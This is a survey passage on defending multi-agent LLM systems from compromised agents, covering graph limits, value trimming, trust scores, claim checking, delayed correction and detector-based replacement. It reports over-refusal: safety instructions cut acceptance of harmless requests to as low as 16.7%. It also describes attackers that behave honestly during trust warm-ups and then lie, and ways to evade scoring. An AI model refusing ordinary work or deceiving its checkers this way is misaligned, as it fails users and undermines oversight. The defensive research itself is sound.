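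Isolation can also suit searches, because one agent's failure need not spoil another's result. Anthropic compared agents that searched separately for security flaws in software with 45 agents that shared a forum. The separate agents found 21 flaws and the cooperating agents found 266, but the cooperating agents used about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, the cost per flaw was similar. The groups had only 12 flaws in common, so each found some that the other missed.

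Isolation works poorly when agents hold different facts, share a budget or have to build on each other's work. Such teams can still hide each agent's answer until all have committed when they make particular decisions. For example, coding agents could write software together, while several reviewers that took no part in the discussion each decide separately whether to accept it.

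## Changing links, trust and checks

Agents that hold different facts or build on each other's work have to keep reading each other's messages. Their developers can still limit a compromised agent's effect by changing which agents are connected, giving some messages less weight or checking messages before they are delivered. All of these measures also interfere with honest messages.

### Redrawing the network

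The simplest change is to limit the number of links each agent can have, so that no agent becomes a hub. In the naming-game simulations by Passaro and colleagues, attackers in the best-connected positions typically needed more than twice as many agents on the network with more evenly distributed links as on the very uneven one. Attackers in random positions needed slightly fewer agents on the more even network. A limit on links therefore seems to help mainly against attackers who can choose which agents to compromise.

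Limiting how many links each agent can have slows communication. In a star of 1,000 agents, the centre reaches everyone in one step. If no agent may have more than four links, a message needs at least six steps to reach everyone, because it can reach at most 4 agents in the first step, 12 more in the second, 36 in the third and so on.

A degree limit doesn't restrict a bridge with few links, so the remedy is to add a second route between the groups. In the nine-agent network with two groups of four, the bridge B has a betweenness of 16. Linking an ordinary member of one group to an ordinary member of the other cuts this to 3. Those two members then have the highest betweenness, at 9 each. B can no longer cut the groups off from each other, but it can still alter the reports it forwards. An agent that receives two different versions of a report knows that something is wrong, but not which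 version to believe. With a third independent route, it could accept the majority version.

Developers can also remove links from a dense network. Shen and colleagues found that this weakened the effect of one wrong agent, but that the densest network gained the most from one correct agent. Removing links may therefore make a group safer but less accurate.

### Can one graph be accurate and safe?

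Niu and colleagues worked out when a single graph can provide both accuracy and safety. Each agent needs enough neighbours to be accurate, because it takes a majority vote over its own answer and theirs. But it can't have too many, because safety requires that each agent that adopts a false claim pass it on to fewer than one other agent on average.

In their example with 32 agents, each agent is right 65% of the time and the target is for the vote to be right 90% of the time. This takes 17 independent answers, the agent's own and those of 16 neighbours. An agent that holds the claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before somebody corrects it. If an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability $q$ and every agent has $k$ links, each early adoption causes $0.12\,qk$ more on average. The claim dies out if $0.12\,qk$ is below 1.

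| Chance of adoption after exposure ($q$) | Links per agent at which the claim dies out | Links per agent that meet both goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

An uneven network can't help in the last case. If every agent has at least 16 links, the spectral radius is at least 16, and it reaches that minimum when every agent has exactly 16 links.

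More accurate agents reduce the conflict considerably. If each agent were right 80% of the time, four neighbours would be enough for the 90% target. Even with $q = 2/3$, each early adoption would then cause only 0.32 more adoptions.

The conflict also depends on every link having a fixed strength. If each sender instead splits a fixed message budget across its links, adding links doesn't change the threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated both cases with $q = 2/3$ and counted how often a claim spread to at least seven agents. With fixed-strength links, this happened in 27% of runs when agents had 16 links and 58% when they had 30. With a fixed budget, it happened in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the number of links.

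Limiting how much each agent can send is therefore a promising defence, but it also weakens honest messages. The accuracy calculation assumes that an agent gets a full answer from every neighbour, and the simulations didn't include the vote. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so 16 neighbours running on the same model would probably fall short of 90% accuracy.

### Trimming extreme values

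An agent can also protect itself by ignoring the most extreme values it hears. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a rule of this kind that uses only local information. It is known as W-MSR, for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The agent picks a number $F$, the most compromised neighbours it expects to have. In each round it then does the following:

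1. It compares its neighbours' values with its own.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Of the values below its own, it discards the $F$ lowest in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose an agent's value is 12 and it hears 10, 11, 13 and 90. The plain average of all five numbers is 27.2. With $F = 1$, the agent discards 10 and 90 and averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12.

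A less extreme lie gains an attacker little. If a false value above an honest agent's own survives the trimming, the agent must have discarded $F$ values at least as high. The attacker controls at most $F$ neighbours, including the one whose value survived, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour. The surviving lie is therefore no higher than a value an honest agent reported. The same holds for low values, so honest agents always stay within the range of the honest agents' starting values.

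Staying in this range doesn't guarantee that the agents will agree. Suppose there are two groups of five agents, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With $F = 1$, every agent discards the only value it receives from the other group, so no agent ever changes its value, even without an attacker. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses an example of this kind to show that having many links is not enough to guarantee agreement.

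The network must instead be $r$-robust for a large enough $r$, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. W-MSR brings all honest agents to agreement if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and no honest agent has more than $F$ compromised neighbours. Of an agent's $2F+1$ outside neighbours, up to $F$ may be lying and the agent may discard the values of $F$ honest ones, which leaves at least one honest outside value for it to use. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that some $2F$-robust networks fail, so the requirement can't be loosened to $2F$ in general.

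A complete graph needs at least five agents to meet this condition for one attacker, while a star of any size fails it. An agent at the edge of a star hears only from the hub. If $F = 1$, it discards the hub's value whenever the two differ and so never learns anything, and if $F = 0$, it accepts whatever the hub sends. Checking whether a large network meets the condition can be impractical. The problem is coNP-complete, according to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

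Trimming also removes outliers reported by honest agents. If the agent that reported 90 had the only working sensor, the group would ignore the one correct reading. The rule therefore works poorly for teams whose members hold different facts.

Text is much harder to trim than numbers. Three plans for fixing a bug have no highest or lowest, so a developer would need some way to measure how different they are, and an attacker could write a plan that looks ordinary by that measure. Agents could trim the probabilities they assign to fixed answers, but a program would have to do this before the language model reads the messages, because a model told to ignore extreme messages has already read them. Even then, a moderate number can come with a very persuasive argument.

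### Trust scores

W-MSR treats all neighbours alike, even those with a record of being wrong. Abedini and colleagues tested trust scores based on questions whose answers the system's owner knows. Each agent's score depends on the answer it gives before hearing its peers. The owner writes the score next to every message the agent sends, and tells recipients to rank their peers by score and follow the answer with the most trusted support.

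In the warm-up version, each agent first answers ten test questions. Its score is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. In the version with random updates, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. Another version combines the two.

They tried these scores against an attacker that is always wrong, and against an adaptive attacker that answers correctly during the warm-up and lies afterwards. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of honest agents misled, as before), averaged over the three attacker positions:

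| Attacker | Trust scores | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | None | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always wrong | Random updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Always wrong | Warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive | Warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive | Warm-up and random updates | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

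Trust scores worked well against the attacker that was always wrong. The paper says they helped every model, but random updates made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse. Against the adaptive attacker, fixed scores were much worse than no scores, raising the attacker's average success rate across the five models from 0.22 to 0.73.

The attacker's higher score can't fully explain this. If it scores 1 and four honest peers score 0.64 each, it has 28% of the total score among a listener's peers in a complete graph, up from 20% with equal scores. A weighted count would still favour the honest peers. The models probably deferred to the highest-scoring peer instead of adding up the scores as instructed.

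Random updates after the warm-up repaired most of the damage, but the average only returned to 0.22, its level without trust scores. For three of the five models, the attacker still did better than without the defence. Abedini and colleagues call the combination a practical compromise. That seems too generous if attackers are likely to know about the warm-up, although the researchers call this the worst case.

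A more patient attacker than the one in this test could lie on only one important question, with an 80% chance that the owner doesn't check it. It could also give a correct first answer and then argue for a different one, because the scores depend only on first answers. To make either attack harder, the owner would need known answers to many real questions, and a team that already has those answers has less need for a discussion. The owner also becomes a hub, since whoever sets the scores decides which agents the others follow.

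### Checking claims on the way

Trust scores rate the sender, but an honest agent can still pass on a false claim. Xie and colleagues therefore built a software layer that intercepts every message, splits it into single claims, and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record stores where each claim came from, when it appeared, and which other claims it supports or contradicts.

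The layer lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer blocks the message and returns it with the evidence so the sender can rewrite it. The mode determines how it handles other claims. Speed mode labels them as uncertain and lets them through. Balanced mode checks uncertain claims from aggregators, summarizers and decision-makers, whose errors reach the most agents. Strict mode checks all uncertain claims. A check combines a search of a knowledge base with a language model's judgement.

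The researchers compared these modes with three other defences in three of the six frameworks they had studied earlier. In one, agents reviewed their own messages before sending them. Another filtered whole messages, and the third restricted which agent could hand work to which. The averages were:

| Defence | Final product free of the error | Product also usable | Tokens per usable, error-free product |
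|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Whole-message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Routing restrictions | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The whole-message filter and the routing restrictions kept most errors out largely by stopping the work. The layer can remove one false claim and let the rest of the message through, which is probably why teams using it usually finished the work.

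Xie and colleagues report that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs, but this figure is the average for Speed mode, and some settings fall below it. A third of the runs in that average used plainly worded false claims, which rarely succeed even without the layer. The other runs used errors disguised in one of two ways. In LangGraph, a star network, Speed mode blocked only 58% of errors with one disguise. Balanced mode blocked 86%, and Strict mode did no better. All three modes blocked 77% of errors with the other disguise.

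Extra checks at hubs therefore helped in the star, at least against one disguise, but raised token use there from about 14,000 to 38,000. They didn't help in AutoGen's complete graph, where Speed mode already kept out at least 97% of the disguised errors. These results are consistent with checks mattering most where many agents depend on one sender.

Finding false claims without blocking them helped little. With blocking switched off in Strict mode, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The teams without blocking also used nearly five times as many tokens as undefended teams.

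The record also creates a new risk, because once it includes a false claim, the layer will block true claims that contradict that claim. The knowledge base may also contain nothing about a company's internal project, but the source information could still reveal that three agreeing reports all trace back to one agent.

### Corrections that arrive late

A check takes time, and the agents keep talking while they wait for the result. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what happens when corrections are based on out-of-date opinions. Let $x_t$ be an agent's error in round $t$. If nothing else changes the error, a verifier with a delay of $\delta$ rounds and a strength of $\beta$ gives

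$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \beta\, x_{t-\delta}$$

Suppose the error has been 1 for several rounds, and the verifier subtracts 80% of the error from two rounds ago. The error then goes to 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56. The verifier keeps correcting an error that is no longer there, so the agent overshoots, and each swing is larger than the last. The error settles at zero only if

$$\beta < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}\right)$$

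The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two rounds and 0.28 for five, so a slower verifier has to make gentler corrections.

It isn't clear how much this matters for language models. Overshooting is possible when an agent estimates a number such as a price, but not when it identifies which version of a library a project needs. Itkin had language models estimate numbers while an outside program calculated the corrections. In an analysis that Itkin calls exploratory, errors varied more at longer delays for five of six models. A larger test with 400 factual questions didn't show whether a longer delay increased or reduced the variation, largely because the agents often declined to answer. For factual claims, the better reason to check quickly is that agents build more work on an error the longer it goes uncorrected.

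Itkin also asks where to place correctors, agents that have access to verified evidence and pull their neighbours toward the truth. The proposed method adds correctors one at a time, placing each where it most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances push the group from the truth. The method achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction.

In an example with three fully linked groups of five agents, joined in a row by single links, eight correctors reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Placing them at random reduced it to 2.5 on average, and placing them on the agents with the most links reduced it only to 2.9. The agents with the most links are at the ends of the links between groups, so they are next to each other and their corrections overlap. This result is consistent with the case for checking hubs, because a check on a hub's messages stops a false claim before it spreads,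 while a corrector works on its neighbours, so it helps to spread correctors out.

The advantage over random placement is small. The guarantee applies to random disturbances, but not to an attacker that always pushes in the same direction. Itkin gives a six-agent example in which the placement that scores better on this measure has a larger average squared error when the push is constant.

### Detecting and replacing agents

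Other defences try to find the compromised agent and remove it. *G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the conversation as a graph of agents and messages. It trains a graph neural network, which takes each agent's connections into account, to spot agents that behave abnormally, then isolates them. It also works on larger groups than it was trained on.

Isolating a compromised agent can leave behind others that believe its claim and keep repeating it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected. When a defence dealt with the attackers but not the infected agents, attacks through agents' tools succeeded 30% more often than when it dealt with both, and attacks on agents' memories succeeded 11% more often. INFA-Guard looks for both kinds of agent. An infected agent must have got the claim from a neighbour, so an apparent infection with no suspect nearby is probably a false alarm.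 INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it considers safest, and uses a language model to clean up the infected agents' replies.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two detectors on groups of GPT-4o mini agents in random networks. Attack success here is the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly after three rounds:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
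|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| False claims, exam questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| False claims, maths problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Agents' tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Agents' memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard also did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every test with Qwen3-235B. Another defence, AgentSafe, did better than INFA-Guard against the tool attacks (0.3% compared with 3.7%). In groups of 50 agents, INFA-Guard lowered attack success from 17.3% to 9.2% without new training. It increases token use by less than 10%.

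Replacing a suspect agent has a clear advantage over isolating it when the agent is a hub. If the centre of a star network is isolated, no agent can reach any other, while replacing it keeps the links in place. But the replacement is a copy of another agent, including its role and memory, so the team loses a specialist and gains a member that will probably make the same mistakes as the agent it was copied from.

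False alarms make this loss more likely. In a team of 50 with a single attacker, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents will flag two or three of them. Honest agents that disagree with everyone else may be especially likely to look abnormal. INFA-Guard also needs labelled examples of attacks to train on, and it can't act until there has been at least one round of conversation. In a complete graph, a claim may already have reached everyone by then.

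### What suspicion costs

Making the agents themselves more suspicious is easier, but they may then refuse reasonable requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the effects on both safety and willingness to accept reasonable requests. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and gave one of them malicious instructions meant to cause an explosion. They counted a run as safe if no agent carried out the instructions.

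Some agents received general safety instructions. Others received a planted memory, which the researchers call a vaccine, of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents refuse such requests, and an active version, in which they also work to stop the spread. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately asked agents to do things that were unusual but harmless. The averages across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, were:

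| Defence | Safe runs | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Both kinds of defence made the laboratory safer, but only the instructions reduced cooperation. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was safe in every run but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. This defence would have looked perfect in a test that measured only safety. The planted memories may have worked better because a concrete example shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, while a general warning makes every unusual request seem suspicious.

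The averages hide large differences between models. With active instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's safe runs fell from 86.1% to 66.7%. GPT-4o mini was safe in half of its runs with or without the passive memory. These models are old, and the study covered only one laboratory and one type of attack. The researchers also measured cooperation by single replies to odd requests, so the study doesn't show how much laboratory work the agents would have completed under each defence.
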